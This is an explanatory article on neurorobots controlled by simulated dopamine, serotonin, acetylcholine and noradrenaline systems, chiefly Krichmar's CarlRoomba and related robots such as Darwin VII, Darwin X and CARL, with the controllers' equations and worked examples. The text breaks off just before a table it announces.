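# Neurorobots with simulated dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine systems

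## What neuromodulators do and why they were put into robots

A neurorobot is a physical robot controlled by a simulation of part of a nervous system. In some neurorobots, the simulation includes neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that reach large parts of the brain and change how neurons respond or learn. The best-known of these robots is CarlRoomba. Jeffrey Krichmar, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, built it from an iRobot Create (a programmable relative of the Roomba vacuum cleaner), a laser range finder and a netbook.

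*A neurorobotic platform to test the influence of neuromodulatory signaling* (Krichmar, 2013) describes a representative four-minute run. The robot starts beside its docking station, in the corner of a dark plywood arena of 3.7 square metres. At first it keeps mostly to the walls, and after about a minute it begins to explore. Two minutes in, the lights come on for ten seconds. Simulated serotonin jumps, and the robot goes back to following the walls and searching for its dock. At about 210 seconds, after serotonin has fallen again, the laser twice detects an object. Simulated dopamine rises and the robot heads for the centre of the arena, where a cardboard column stands.

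Krichmar calls the robot's behavior "anxious" when it follows walls or seeks its dock, and "curious" when it drives into open space or up to an object. He took the words from research on rodents, and so far they describe only what the robot does. Whether they could mean more depends on how the controller works and how much of a real brain it models.

### Where the four systems start and what Krichmar has them do

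Most neurons send brief, specific messages to the particular cells they connect to. A neuromodulator is a chemical signal that reaches large parts of the brain and changes how neurons respond or learn. *Neuromodulation*, by researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, says that it regulates the excitability of other neural elements (how readily they fire) and their plasticity (how readily their connections change). *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* (Avery and Krichmar, 2017) describes the sources of these signals as small pools of neurons, with roughly thousands of cells in a rodent and tens of thousands in a human. A similar arrangement is attractive in a robot controller because a few numbers can shift the behaviour of a whole network.

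Dopamine comes from two neighbouring areas of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra pars compacta. Krichmar associates it with reward and curiosity. The case for reward rests on a similarity to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent adjusts its choices according to the rewards it receives. The agent computes an error, roughly the difference between the reward it got and the reward it expected, and dopamine neurons fire in a pattern that closely follows that error. Avery and Krichmar also review evidence for the role in curiosity, which is that the same neurons respond to new or striking events whether or not a reward comes with them. In CarlRoomba, detecting an object is therefore enough to excite the dopamine neuron.

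Serotonin neurons in the raphe nuclei of the brainstem project to almost the whole forebrain. Krichmar's scheme links serotonin to risk and withdrawal. Much of the human evidence comes from acute tryptophan depletion, which temporarily lowers volunteers' serotonin through a low-protein diet and an amino-acid drink that lacks tryptophan, the raw material of serotonin. Crockett and colleagues, whose experiments Avery and Krichmar summarise, found that after depletion, the prospect of punishment was less effective at stopping people from responding in a task that sometimes required them to hold back.

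Noradrenaline (norepinephrine in American usage) comes from the locus coeruleus, also in the brainstem, and reaches nearly every brain region except the basal ganglia. Its neurons fire in response to new or salient stimuli, and the response fades if no reward follows. The acetylcholine neurons relevant here are in the basal forebrain. Krichmar (2015), in the slides *Cognitive Anteater Robotics Laboratory (CARL)*, cites evidence that removing their projections to the cortex impairs the ability to increase attentional effort.

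In Krichmar's account, acetylcholine and noradrenaline both handle attention and novelty. CarlRoomba combines them into a single attentional filter that passes rare events and blocks repeated ones. Krichmar and Hwu (2022), in *Design Principles for Neurorobotics*, separate their roles, with acetylcholine tracking unreliability that the animal already knows about and noradrenaline signalling violations of what it expected. Researchers dispute how well the roles assigned to all four neuromodulators fit real brains, especially the opposition between serotonin and dopamine.

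### Bursts, background levels and value

Neuromodulator neurons have two modes of activity: phasic, a short burst that follows an event, and tonic, a slowly changing background level. In the locus coeruleus, phasic bursts disappear when tonic activity is too low or too high, and animals perform best in between. Building on this, Aston-Jones and Cohen proposed in 2005 that phasic firing accompanies exploiting a rewarding task, while high tonic firing makes an animal distractible and so frees it to explore.

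The mode, phasic or tonic, can also change how a chemical affects the cells that receive it. In the striatum, a large structure involved in selecting actions, phasic dopamine mainly acts on receptors that excite the receiving cells, whereas researchers think tonic dopamine acts on receptors that inhibit them. Avery and Krichmar note that more recent recordings have made this distinction less clear.

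CarlRoomba uses a much simpler version. A phasic burst can make the robot switch behaviour at once, and the tonic level makes one set of actions more likely than another for a while afterwards. Krichmar modelled only phasic responses in an earlier controller and added tonic levels in 2013. In the run with the flash of light, the burst of serotonin sent the robot to the walls, and the raised tonic level kept it there for more than a minute after the lights went out.

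Both modes need a rule for which events should trigger a signal. The value system, the part of a controller that marks events as good, bad or important for the robot, supplies this rule. Krichmar (2010), in *Neurorobotics*, describes the biological version as a non-specific signal that biases many small changes in the strength of connections towards what the whole organism needs. If an animal's value systems respond positively to something it does, the connections active at that moment change so that the animal is more likely to do the same thing in a similar situation. A negative response has the opposite effect.

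Learning needs a starting point, so Krichmar and Hwu recommend building in a few innate values that trigger reflexes. The robot can then learn what predicts them. CarlRoomba has only the innate part. Krichmar wired light to serotonin, objects to dopamine and bumps to both, and the robot's experience doesn't change that wiring.

### Why a physical robot

These models could run on a desktop computer with a simulated arena, but Krichmar gives two reasons for using a real robot and arena. First, a simulated world includes its designer's assumptions. A computer-generated object is already separated from its background when the model receives it, whereas a robot looking at something on a wall has to find where the object ends and the wall begins. Second, real surroundings are rich and noisy in ways that would take great effort to program. He adds that building a complete, behaving model forces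 the designer to specify details that a written theory can leave vague, and to make them consistent with one another.

The argument about assumptions applies only in part to CarlRoomba. Krichmar fixed in advance which laser readings count as an object and how bright a camera image must be to count as a threat, so the robot never had to discover either. The argument about noise applies better, because CarlRoomba bumped into things constantly and unpredictably, and its controller had to ignore most of those bumps to get anything done.

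Krichmar and Hwu also stress that researchers can record every simulated neuron for the whole life of the robot and cut any connection at will, which no one can do in a living animal. This advantage comes from simulating the nervous system, so it would remain if the body were simulated too. A real body also lets researchers put the robot through much the same procedure as an animal, in a real room, and compare the two.

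### The open-field test

For CarlRoomba that procedure was the open-field test, one of the oldest and simplest in rodent research. An experimenter puts a mouse or rat into an enclosed arena, gives it no task, and tracks where it goes. The traditional measures are the length of the path and the share of time the animal spends away from the walls. Researchers interpret time near the walls as anxiety and time in the centre as exploration. This is an inference from position, and a drug that only makes a mouse move more could also change the measurements. The interpretation is still consistent with how rodents live, since they prefer the dark and an open floor gives them no cover.

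Fonio, Benjamini and Golani (2009), in *Freedom of movement and the stability of its unfolding in free exploration of mice*, studied a gentler variant in which mice could enter a new arena from the safety of a home cage and go back whenever they liked. The mice built up their movements in a fixed order. In the paper's numbered sequence, they stayed near the nest in steps 1 to 4, made circuits along the border in steps 5 to 9, and crossed the centre in steps 10 and 11. According to Krichmar, every mouse followed this pattern, and he used the order of nest, walls and centre as the standard for his robot.

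The docking station represented the nest, and the flash of light represented stress. Krichmar used the flash because he supposed that the move to a new place had unsettled the mice, and he saw no easy way to give a robot a familiar home to be moved from. This substitution limits the comparison, because the robot can visit places in the same order as the mice for different reasons. The mice went from nest to centre as a strange place became familiar, while the robot went from docking station to centre most clearly as the effect of the flash wore off.

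### A general controller for artificial agents

In 2008, Krichmar proposed in *Adaptive Behavior* that the neuromodulatory system could serve as a general framework for controlling artificial agents. Krichmar and Hwu restate the proposal's two premises. The first is that all the neuromodulatory systems make an organism decisive when its surroundings call for action and leave it free to explore when nothing is pressing. The second is that the systems differ mainly in the events that activate them.

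Krichmar's second premise in 2008, that the neuromodulators have much the same effect but respond to different events, is a strong claim. Kenji Doya, a computational neuroscientist, had instead assigned each neuromodulator to a different quantity in reinforcement learning. Dopamine carried the error in predicted reward, serotonin set how heavily the agent discounts distant rewards, and acetylcholine set the speed of learning. Krichmar's scheme is far easier to build, because the designer lists the events that matter, connects each to a system, and lets any strong response force a decision. CarlRoomba follows this scheme only in part. Its dopamine and serotonin neurons obey the same equations, but they favour opposite behaviours, and serotonin also suppresses dopamine.

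In a 2013 *Profile* of Krichmar's laboratory in the IEEE Intelligent Informatics Bulletin, its members recalled suggesting that a machine modelled on these systems might show the complexity and flexibility of higher animals. By then they had used the idea in models of attention, in software agents that played games of conflict and cooperation against people, and in robot controllers. *Control of autonomous robots using the principles of neuromodulation*, a conference paper listed by Georgia Southern University, describes a simple robot from outside the laboratory that uses the same scheme, with dopamine neurons for curiosity, serotonin neurons for risk aversion, and acetylcholine and noradrenaline neurons for focusing attention and selecting actions.

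Part of the case for all this was dissatisfaction with existing robots, whose controllers engineers had tailored to specific missions. Krichmar went through the main types in 2010:

- Behaviour-based robots, which link sensor readings to actions through layers of simple rules, did not learn from experience or adapt when the environment changed.
- Probabilistic controllers, which reason explicitly about uncertainty in what the robot senses and does, needed an accurate model of its sensors and motors.
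- Robots that ran on reinforcement learning pursued expected reward and had no way of dealing with attention, novelty or threat.

In a 2012 paper, Krichmar also discussed evolutionary robots, whose controllers improve through simulated selection, but only towards a goal the designer has specified.

The complaint about reinforcement learning was too sweeping even then, because an engineer can bring novelty into a reward-driven robot by making novelty rewarding. By 2007 Oudeyer and colleagues had given a Sony AIBO robot dog a motivation to explore and learn new things. It moved from easy situations to harder ones and avoided those where it could learn nothing. Krichmar and Hwu themselves cite this work with approval.

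The criticism of behaviour-based robots also applies to CarlRoomba, which gets used to repeated events but learns nothing about what they lead to. Krichmar acknowledges that his method resembles the classic behaviour-based ones in how it arbitrates between actions, but it adds an internal state that outlasts the event that caused it. A bump soon after the flash of light tends to send the robot to the wall, while the same bump a minute or two later can send it into the open. An earlier robot, described by Cox and Krichmar in 2009, did learn, mainly through the phasic burst.

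## Short bursts that teach the robot or make it decide

A phasic burst can teach a neurorobot by changing the connections that are active at the time, or force a decision by helping one of several competing actions to win. In Cox and Krichmar's robot the burst did both, so it is hard to tell which effect produced a given behaviour. Some earlier robots used bursts only to teach, so they are easier to start with.

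### A learning rule with three factors

Donald Hebb's rule strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together. Used alone in a robot, it would strengthen any response that coincided with a sight or sound, including responses that didn't help the robot. Value-dependent learning adds a third factor, so each connection changes according to the activity of the neurons at each end and the value system's signal at that moment.

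Krichmar and Edelman (2002), in *Machine Psychology*, put this kind of learning into Darwin VII, a wheeled robot with a camera, two microphones and a gripper. *Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* (Edelman, 2007) sets out the task and the equations. Darwin VII roamed a black-walled enclosure scattered with six-centimetre metal cubes. When a cube came between the gripper's jaws, the robot picked it up and "tasted" it by measuring how well its sides conducted electricity. Good-tasting cubes conducted strongly, had stripes on top and gave off a 3.9 kHz tone. Bad-tasting cubes conducted weakly, had white blobs on top and gave off a 3.3 kHz tone.

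The simulated nervous system had about 20,000 units and some 450,000 connections. Each unit represented the average activity of roughly 100 real neurons over a fifth of a second. Two groups of motor units competed, one for approaching a cube and one for backing away, and the robot responded once the difference in their activity exceeded 0.3. At first, only taste could make the difference that large, through connections that never changed. The visual and auditory areas also connected to both motor groups. These connections were initially too weak to have any effect, but they could strengthen.

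Taste excited the value system as well, and the value system's output, V, entered the learning rule:

Δc = V × [η × pre × post × B(post) − ε × (c − c₀)]

In this equation, c is the strength of a connection, Δc is the change in it, pre and post are the activity of the sending and receiving units, and η is the learning rate. The function B is negative when the receiving unit is weakly active and positive once its activity passes a threshold, so a connection weakens when the two units are weakly active together and strengthens when they are strongly active together. The last term returns the connection towards its starting strength, c₀, at a rate set by ε. Edelman's printed equation omits the sending unit's activity, but he lists it among the factors in his text and includes it in his rule for connections without a value signal.

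When the robot has just gripped a striped cube, the camera still has the stripes in view, so the units that respond to stripes are active. The taste activates the approach units through the fixed wiring. V builds up over about a second, and while it is high, the connections from the stripe units to the approach units strengthen. After enough repetitions, the sight of stripes triggers an approach before the robot has tasted anything. With a blob cube, the same process links the blob units to the units for backing away. The rule multiplies value by current activity and keeps no record of earlier activity, so it helps that the robot can still see a cube while tasting it.

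V is positive for both good and bad tastes because unit activity runs only from 0 to 1. It signals when the robot should learn, and the fixed wiring from taste to action determines what the robot learns. This is simpler than the scheme Krichmar described in 2010, in which negative value reverses the direction of the change.

The seven "subjects" were the same physical robot trained with seven different random sets of starting connections. At first they picked up good and bad cubes equally often. After ten encounters with each kind, Edelman reports, they responded correctly more than 90% of the time. Each subject ended up with its own pattern of changed connections, though all learned to sort the cubes in much the same way. The abstract of Krichmar's talk *Machine Psychology* (2002) also mentions second-order conditioning, in which a cue gains its power from another learned cue rather than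 from the taste.

The task suited the robot, however, because Darwin VII's early visual area had built-in detectors for blobs and for short horizontal and vertical lines, exactly the features that distinguished the cubes. Edelman stresses that devices of this kind learn to categorise what they sense without prior instruction. Darwin VII did have to learn which patterns of detector activity belonged together and which action went with each, but it didn't have to discover which features to look for.

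### Learning from the error in a prediction

Nothing in Darwin VII's rule separates a taste the robot expected from one that surprised it. The hundredth good cube excites the value system at least as much as the first. The prediction error that dopamine neurons follow does separate the two, and its standard form is the temporal-difference error:

error = reward now + γ × prediction now − previous prediction

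Each prediction estimates the total future reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. A positive error strengthens the connections involved, and a negative error weakens them.

In a simple example, a light comes just before a reward of 1 on the first three encounters, and the experimenter withholds the reward on the fourth. Here γ is 1, and the robot corrects its prediction by half of each error. No further reward is due after the first, so the middle term is 0 and the error is the reward minus the earlier prediction.

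| Encounter | Prediction when the light appears | Reward | Error when the reward is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | +0.25 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0 | −0.875 |

As the prediction improves, the error at the reward shrinks and the light starts to produce an error too. The robot can't foresee the light, so its prediction jumps from 0 to 0.875 when the light appears on the fourth encounter, and that jump counts as a positive error. In effect, the burst moves from the reward to the event that predicts it. If the reward then doesn't arrive, the error turns sharply negative.

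In *Neuromodulation and plasticity in an autonomous robot*, Sporns and Alexander (2002) modelled parts of the dopamine and noradrenaline systems in a robot and used the output as a value signal for connections across the network. During training with rewards, the model learned to produce tonic and phasic signals that represented predictions and prediction errors. If an expected reward was late or missing, a negative signal appeared when the reward was due, which showed that the model had learned this timing. In a simulation that also included unpleasant stimuli, the model developed both reward-seeking and aversive behaviour.

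Darwin X, a later robot from Edelman's institute, used a similar error to learn its way around. It faced a dry version of the Morris water maze, a test in which a rat swims through cloudy water until it finds a platform below the surface. Darwin X's platform was a disc of reflective black paper on a black floor. Its camera couldn't detect the disc, but an infrared sensor could at close range. Reaching the disc gave a reward of 1, and the error was 1 minus the value system's activity 13 simulation cycles earlier. Elsewhere in the enclosure, the error was the rise or fall in that activity over the same interval, so the connections behind a heading grew stronger if it led towards more promising places. Bumping into a wall weakened the connections behind the heading that had led there.

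Darwin X could not have learned to find the platform with Darwin VII's unsigned signal. A single set of motor units chose its heading, with no separate group for backing away, so a signal that was the same for walls and platform would have strengthened its tendency to head toward both. Nine subjects had 16 trials each, and their median search time fell from 532 seconds in the first four to 224 seconds in the last four. Edelman adds that when the experimenters removed the platform, a trained Darwin X concentrated its search where the platform had been, as a trained rat does.

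What a robot learns from reward also depends on how its surroundings deliver the reward, which the robot can change unintentionally. Sporns and Alexander found that their neuromodulatory system developed differently in different environments. *embedded neuromodulation* (2007), a blog post, summarises experiments by Sporns and colleagues in which a Khepera, a small wheeled research robot, collected reward by gripping red objects. The objects were at first scattered fairly evenly, so rewards came at a fairly regular pace. The robot's movements gradually swept them into clusters. It then went for longer without reward before receiving many rewards in quick succession, and its learned predictions changed to match.

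The researchers suggested that such a loop between behaviour and surroundings might contribute to persistent reward-seeking, and even addiction. They offered this as a hypothesis for future experiments, and a robot gripping red objects is very different from an addicted person. The loop itself is real, though, and a designer who sets only the learning rule would not foresee it.

A robot that learns from reward alone can also get stuck in a habit. *SpikeAEC* (2026) describes a controller for mobile robots in which simulated acetylcholine first suppresses redundant exploration and simulated dopamine then reinforces successful paths. With dopamine alone, the robot kept circling in inefficient loops and never settled on a direct route. Adding acetylcholine brought its paths much closer to an efficient reference, although that reference came from a simulated mouse.

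### A burst that settles a choice

In *Neuromodulation as a robot controller* (2009), Cox and Krichmar wanted a robot to focus on the right object, ignore distractions and respond quickly when something important happened. The robot was called CARL, after Krichmar's Cognitive Anteater Robotics Laboratory. Brian Cox had worked on animatronics for Hollywood films, and CARL had mouse ears, whiskers and a tail. According to *I, CARL* (2008), from the UCI School of Social Sciences, the robot's simulated brain had more than 50,000 neurons and nearly two million connections.

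CARL drove around on what the same article calls a disco floor. The floor had 25 tiles that lit up in different colours, according to *CARL and the Brain* (2009) in the campus newspaper, New University. Green was good, red was bad and the other colours meant nothing. The newspaper names two of these neutral colours, while a figure caption in Krichmar and Hwu implies four. Green tiles sent a positive signal to a receiver on the underside of the robot, and red tiles sent a negative one. CARL had to learn which colour went with which signal and how to respond.

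CARL learned to approach green and flee red. When it approached, the simulated area for green, the dopamine neurons and the "find" motor neurons were all strongly active. When it withdrew, the activity was in the area for red, the serotonin neurons and the "flee" motor neurons. CARL also developed a strong attentional bias towards these two colours and ignored the rest, which Krichmar and Hwu say was a surprise. The bias was visible in both the robot's movements and its simulated brain activity.

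The neurons that select actions receive input from the senses and recurrent input, which is activity already circulating among the network's own neurons. They also inhibit one another, so a strong response to one option suppresses the others. According to Krichmar, a phasic burst amplifies the sensory input and the inhibition relative to the recurrent input.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the sight of the panel favours "find" over "flee" by 0.1, while activity still circulating from earlier favours "flee" by 0.2. Without a burst, "flee" wins by 0.1. If a burst triples the weight of the sensory input and leaves the circulating activity unchanged, the input favours "find" by 0.3, and "find" wins by 0.1. Stronger inhibition between the two groups then widens this lead until the losing group falls silent.

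Without a burst, the circulating activity has more influence and the robot's choice is closer to arbitrary, so it can explore. A burst can affect the choice without specifying which action to take. In the example, it amplified the strongest sensory input, and the connections between colours and actions determined what the robot did.

CARL may not have needed a separate attention system for its selective attention, either. New University reported in November 2009 that the simulated brain had systems for reward and punishment, but that systems for focus and uncertainty, modelled on acetylcholine and noradrenaline, had not been added yet. If that describes the robot in the paper, its bias towards red and green came from simulated dopamine and serotonin alone, without anything like CarlRoomba's attentional filter.

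### What remains after the burst

CARL's bursts also changed its connections, so its bias has two possible sources. The robot may have ignored neutral colours because training had strengthened only the pathways for red and green. Or those two colours may have won each time because they set off a burst that immediately amplified them. Krichmar and Hwu's description fits both, since they say that the bias emerged through experience and that bursts focused attention rapidly. Blocking the bursts after training and measuring how much of the bias remained could separate the two explanations.

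Darwin VII should keep nearly all of its learned behaviour if its value system is switched off. The strengthened connections run directly from the visual and auditory areas to the motor areas, so the robot would go on gripping striped cubes. But it could no longer reverse what it had learned. Edelman's group also had the robot relearn after swapping the good and bad tastes, which required new value signals to overwrite the effects of the old ones.

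A burst that only makes the robot decide leaves its connections unchanged, so there is no learning to overwrite later. Once the burst ends, sensory input and inhibition return to their usual weight. CarlRoomba's bursts are of this kind, so only its tonic level could make the flash of light affect its behavior a minute later.

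## How CarlRoomba's controller turns events into behaviour

CarlRoomba's simulated nervous system has 12 neurons, compared with more than 50,000 in CARL, so its calculations can be followed by hand. Three neurons detect events, five represent neuromodulators and four represent behaviours. About once a second, the program reads the sensors, updates the neurons and decides whether to switch behaviour. Krichmar wrote the program in Matlab, and its speed was limited mainly by Matlab's slow input and output.

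### From three events to four states

Each event neuron is either on (1) or off (0). The object neuron turns on when the laser finds something between 12 and 30 degrees wide and less than a metre away, limits that fit a narrow column better than a wall. The light neuron turns on when the camera image's average brightness exceeds 50%. The bump neuron turns on when the robot's contact sensors detect something or when the laser finds anything within 20 cm, even without contact.

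At the other end of the network, each of the four state neurons starts a pre-programmed routine:

- **Wall follow** runs the Create's built-in "mouse" demo, which keeps a wall on the robot's right.
- **Find home** runs its "cover and dock" demo, in which the robot moves about at random until it detects the docking station's infrared beam.
- **Open field** drives the robot towards the most open area the laser can find.
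- **Explore object** drives it towards an object the laser has found.

Krichmar classes the first two routines as anxious and the last two as curious. The network only selects a routine and doesn't steer the robot, so the movements in an "anxious" run along the wall come from a demo that shipped with the robot.

The controller links events to states through one dopamine neuron, one serotonin neuron and three joint acetylcholine/noradrenaline neurons, one for each event. Because acetylcholine and noradrenaline share neurons and equations, the model reduces the four neuromodulators of Krichmar's general scheme to three. It does not include the separate roles that Krichmar and Hwu later gave acetylcholine and noradrenaline. Each joint neuron responds to its own event according to how often and how recently that event has occurred.

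The state neurons loosely represent two parts of the frontal cortex. Krichmar assigns the curious pair to the orbitofrontal cortex, which he associates with an action's expected reward, and the anxious pair to the medial prefrontal cortex, which he associates with the action's expected cost.

| From | To | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Dopamine | 0.5 |
| Light | Serotonin | 0.5 |
| Bump | Dopamine and serotonin | 0.5 each |
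| Each event | Its own acetylcholine/noradrenaline neuron | 1 at the start |
| Dopamine | Open field and explore object | 5 each |
| Serotonin | Wall follow and find home | 5 each |
| Serotonin | Dopamine | −1 |
| Open field and explore object | Dopamine | −1 each |
| Wall follow and find home | Serotonin | −1 each |
| Each state neuron | Every other state neuron | +1 and −1 |

Only the weights from events to the acetylcholine/noradrenaline neurons change during a run. Dopamine supports both curious states equally, so seeing an object doesn't by itself favour exploring it over heading for open floor. Leftover activity and a random term in the state neurons determine which of the two states the robot enters.

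### How active each neuron is

Equation 1 turns a neuron's total input, I, into an activity, n, between 0 and 1:

n(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g × I(t)))

Here t is the current cycle and g is the gain, which sets how sharply activity rises with input. An input of 0 gives an activity of 0.5 at any gain. The acetylcholine/noradrenaline neurons have a gain of 10, so they act almost like switches. An input of 0.5 gives 0.99 and an input of −0.5 gives 0.01. The other neurons have a gain of 2, so the same inputs give 0.73 and 0.27.

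Equation 2 adds up the input to neuron i:

Iᵢ(t) = b + Σ nⱼ(t) × wⱼᵢ(t) + p × nᵢ(t − 1) + tonicᵢ(t)

The baseline, b, is a constant input that most neurons receive. The sum adds up the activity of every neuron j that connects to neuron i, each multiplied by the weight of its connection, wⱼᵢ. The persistence, p, is the fraction of the neuron's previous activity that carries over. The last term is the tonic level, which only dopamine and serotonin have.

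| Neurons | Gain g | Baseline b | Persistence p | Tonic level at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Serotonin | 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Acetylcholine/noradrenaline | 10 | −0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| State | 2 | random, from −1 to 0 | 0.25 | none |

The program draws a new random baseline for each state neuron in every cycle, which makes the robot's choices less predictable. The dopamine and serotonin neurons have no persistence, so their activity does not carry over from one second to the next.

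When nothing happens, each tonic level drifts towards 1, which cancels the baseline of −1. Leaving the state neurons aside, serotonin then has an input of 0 and an activity of 0.5. Its connection to dopamine gives dopamine an input of −0.5, so dopamine's activity is only 0.27. By these weights, a robot that has gone a long time without events still leans towards withdrawal, although Krichmar describes it as settling into a neutral state.

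This inhibition is the model's version of opponency, though whether real brains are wired this way is disputed. Krichmar also had practical reasons for it. A bump excites both systems, so the controller needs a way to choose between them. He wanted a bump to cause withdrawal early in a run and after a stressful event, and thought it could be useful for a robot to start cautiously and take more risks later if conditions allowed.

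The state neurons inhibit the neuromodulator that drives them. When tonic serotonin is 2 and there is no event, the serotonin neuron's input is 1 and its activity is 0.88. If both anxious state neurons become almost fully active, they reduce its input to about −1 and its activity to 0.12. Krichmar interprets this inhibition as a signal that the robot has dealt with the event. He took the idea from a review by Jasinska and colleagues, who suggested that the medial prefrontal cortex inhibits the raphe after an animal has handled a stressful event. He extended it to the orbitofrontal cortex and dopamine.

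The feedback acts only while the state neurons are active and doesn't change the tonic level. It can therefore end a burst of serotonin but still leave the robot prone to withdraw at the next event.

### What the attentional filter controls

Equation 3 adds a further input to each state neuron:

Iᵢ(t) ← Iᵢ(t) + A(t − 1) × [Σ fⱼ(t − 1) × uⱼᵢ + Σ mₖ(t − 1) × vₖᵢ]

A is the combined activity of the three acetylcholine/noradrenaline neurons. In the first sum, fⱼ is the activity of another state neuron and uⱼᵢ, which is −1, is the inhibitory weight between the two. In the second sum, mₖ is the activity of the dopamine or serotonin neuron and vₖᵢ, which is 5, is the weight of its connection to the state neuron. All the activities come from the previous cycle, so an event affects the choice of behaviour about a second later.

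When nothing has happened for a while, A is about 0.02, so a fully active serotonin neuron adds only 0.1 to the input of each anxious state neuron. A new event raises A to about 1, and the same neuron then adds 5.

The program compares the four state neurons at the end of each cycle. If the most active one is above 0.67, the robot enters or stays in that state. Otherwise, it carries on as before. With a gain of 2, an activity of 0.67 requires an input of about 0.35, so an input of 5 is more than enough to trigger a selection. Krichmar set the threshold so that the robot would select an action four or five times a minute.

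An open filter also increases competition between state neurons. The excitatory and inhibitory connections between these neurons have equal weights, so they cancel out in equation 2, but equation 3 increases only the inhibition. Krichmar based this on evidence that acetylcholine and noradrenaline strengthen inhibitory currents in the cortex but not excitatory connections.

The published equations do not make clear whether dopamine and serotonin also reach the state neurons through equation 2, without the filter. If they did, their large weights would let random variation push a state neuron past the threshold fairly often. Krichmar's description of the filter and his target of four or five selections a minute are more consistent with dopamine and serotonin acting only through equation 3.

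Events excite the dopamine and serotonin neurons directly, and the filter controls only how much that excitation affects the choice of behaviour. Because A is a combined total, one new event opens the filter for both chemicals. If the robot has become used to bumps and then sees an object while touching a wall, the object opens the filter, and the serotonin that the bump raised gets through along with the dopamine.

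### Why the robot soon ignores repeated bumps

Equation 4 changes the weight, w, from an event to its acetylcholine/noradrenaline neuron:

- If the event occurs: w(t) = 0.25 × w(t − 1)
- If it doesn't: w(t) = w(t − 1) + (1 − w(t − 1)) / 25

Each event cuts the weight to a quarter of its value, and each cycle without an event restores one twenty-fifth of the difference between the weight and 1. Krichmar writes the multiplier 0.25 as p and the time constant 25 as τ, but reuses both letters in equation 5 with different values.

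When the robot first bumps into something, the weight is 1, so the neuron's input is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 and its activity is 0.99. The filter opens, and the weight drops to 0.25. Another isolated bump can raise the neuron's activity above 0.5 only after the weight has recovered to about 0.5, which takes 10 quiet cycles, or about 10 seconds.

If the robot bumps again after five seconds, the weight has recovered to 0.36, so the neuron's activity reaches only 0.21 and the bump has little effect. The weight still drops to a quarter of its value, 0.09, because equation 4 applies to every bump, whether or not it affects behaviour. The robot then needs 15 seconds without a bump before another can affect what it does. Regular bumps less than about 15 seconds apart soon stop having an effect, although the first one or two may. A robot scraping along a wall can therefore continue without reselecting its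 behaviour every second.

Habituation takes a few cycles because half of the neuron's previous activity carries over. If an event continues, the neuron's activity is 0.99 in the first cycle, 0.92 in the second, 0.56 in the third and 0.11 in the fourth. By this calculation, the ten-second flash of light in the open-field test counts as new for only about three seconds.

The evidence that the filter matters comes mainly from an earlier controller. *A biologically inspired action selection algorithm based on principles of neuromodulation* (Krichmar, 2012) describes a simpler network, tested on a robot. It had the filter but no tonic levels, no inhibition of dopamine by serotonin and no frontal layer to inhibit the neuromodulators. When Krichmar impaired the filter, the robot responded to every event and constantly switched behaviour. He did not repeat this test in the 2013 experiments.

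Muhammad (2014), in *Neuromodulation Based Control of Autonomous Robots on a Cloud Computing Platform*, rebuilt the 2012 network on a TurtleBot, a small research robot with a depth camera. The four events in his version were an object, a low battery, a bump and the infrared beam from the docking station. He made the robot distracted by holding the acetylcholine/noradrenaline neurons at 1, which kept the filter open. In a laboratory full of tables and chairs, the robot then switched between states more quickly than with a working filter.

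This agrees with Krichmar's result, though Muhammad shows only one single-robot run of the simple network in each mode. His controller took about 14 seconds per cycle, so it could make only about 21 decisions in a five-minute run. The equations are a better reason to expect the effect. Holding all three filter neurons at 1 in the 2013 network would keep A at 3, so dopamine and serotonin would push the state neurons towards a decision every second, whether or not anything had happened.

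### Tonic levels as a record of recent events

Muhammad made his robot cautious or bold by changing its wiring. He connected bumps to serotonin in the risk-averse mode and to dopamine in the risk-taking mode. CarlRoomba's bump neuron connects to both, and the tonic levels determine which one prevails. Muhammad chose the mode before each run, but CarlRoomba can shift between caution and boldness while it is driving.

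Equation 5 updates each tonic level:

- If an event passes the filter: tonic(t) = 1.25 × tonic(t − 1)
- If not: tonic(t) = tonic(t − 1) + (1 − tonic(t − 1)) / τ

An event passes when the activity of its acetylcholine/noradrenaline neuron is above 0.5. Krichmar doesn't state which events raise dopamine and which raise serotonin, but the wiring suggests that objects raise dopamine, light raises serotonin and bumps raise both. The larger the time constant, τ, the more slowly either level returns to 1. Krichmar relates τ to reuptake, the process by which cells clear a neuromodulator after releasing it. A larger τ corresponds to slower reuptake.

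In the standard version of the robot, τ is 50 for both chemicals. Serotonin starts at 2.0, which is 1.0 above its resting level. Each quiet cycle removes one fiftieth of the remaining excess. After 60 quiet cycles, or one minute, the excess is 0.98^60, or about 0.30, and the tonic level is 1.30. With τ at 150, the level after the same minute would be 1.67. With τ at 1, the level returns to 1 in the first quiet cycle, so serotonin can still respond to events, but the effect fades almost immediately.

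The flash of light can undo two minutes of this decline. If no bumps interfere, serotonin has fallen to about 1.1 by the time the lights come on. The light passes the filter for three cycles, and each cycle multiplies the level by 1.25, raising it to about 2.1. The robot is then roughly as prone to withdraw as it was at the start of the run.

Equation 5 has no upper limit, so only the filter and the return towards 1 keep the levels down. Suppose the robot bumps into something every 15 seconds, which is about the highest regular rate at which bumps keep passing the filter. With τ at 50, serotonin would approach a range of about 4 to 5. With τ at 150, it would gain more from each bump than it lost before the next, so it would keep rising as long as the bumps continued. Slower reuptake could therefore delay recovery or, if the robot keeps bumping into things, prevent it.

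The tonic level affects the response to any event that comes next. In Muhammad's version, by contrast, an event temporarily strengthened its own connection to dopamine or serotonin, so this memory mattered only when the same event happened again.

A tonic level biases the robot's decision when a new event opens the filter. While the filter is closed, the robot continues its current behaviour even if the level changes, so a long stretch of wall following isn't enough to show that serotonin is still high.

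### How the same bump leads to withdrawal or exploration

Let S be the tonic level of serotonin, D the tonic level of dopamine and s the activity of the serotonin neuron. If we ignore feedback from the state neurons, a bump gives the two neurons these inputs:

- Serotonin: −1 + 0.5 + S
- Dopamine: −1 + 0.5 + D − s

Dopamine outweighs serotonin only if D is greater than S + s. During a bump, the serotonin neuron's activity, s, is at least 0.73 when S is 1 or more, so D must exceed S by more than 0.73. The table shows the results for three situations.

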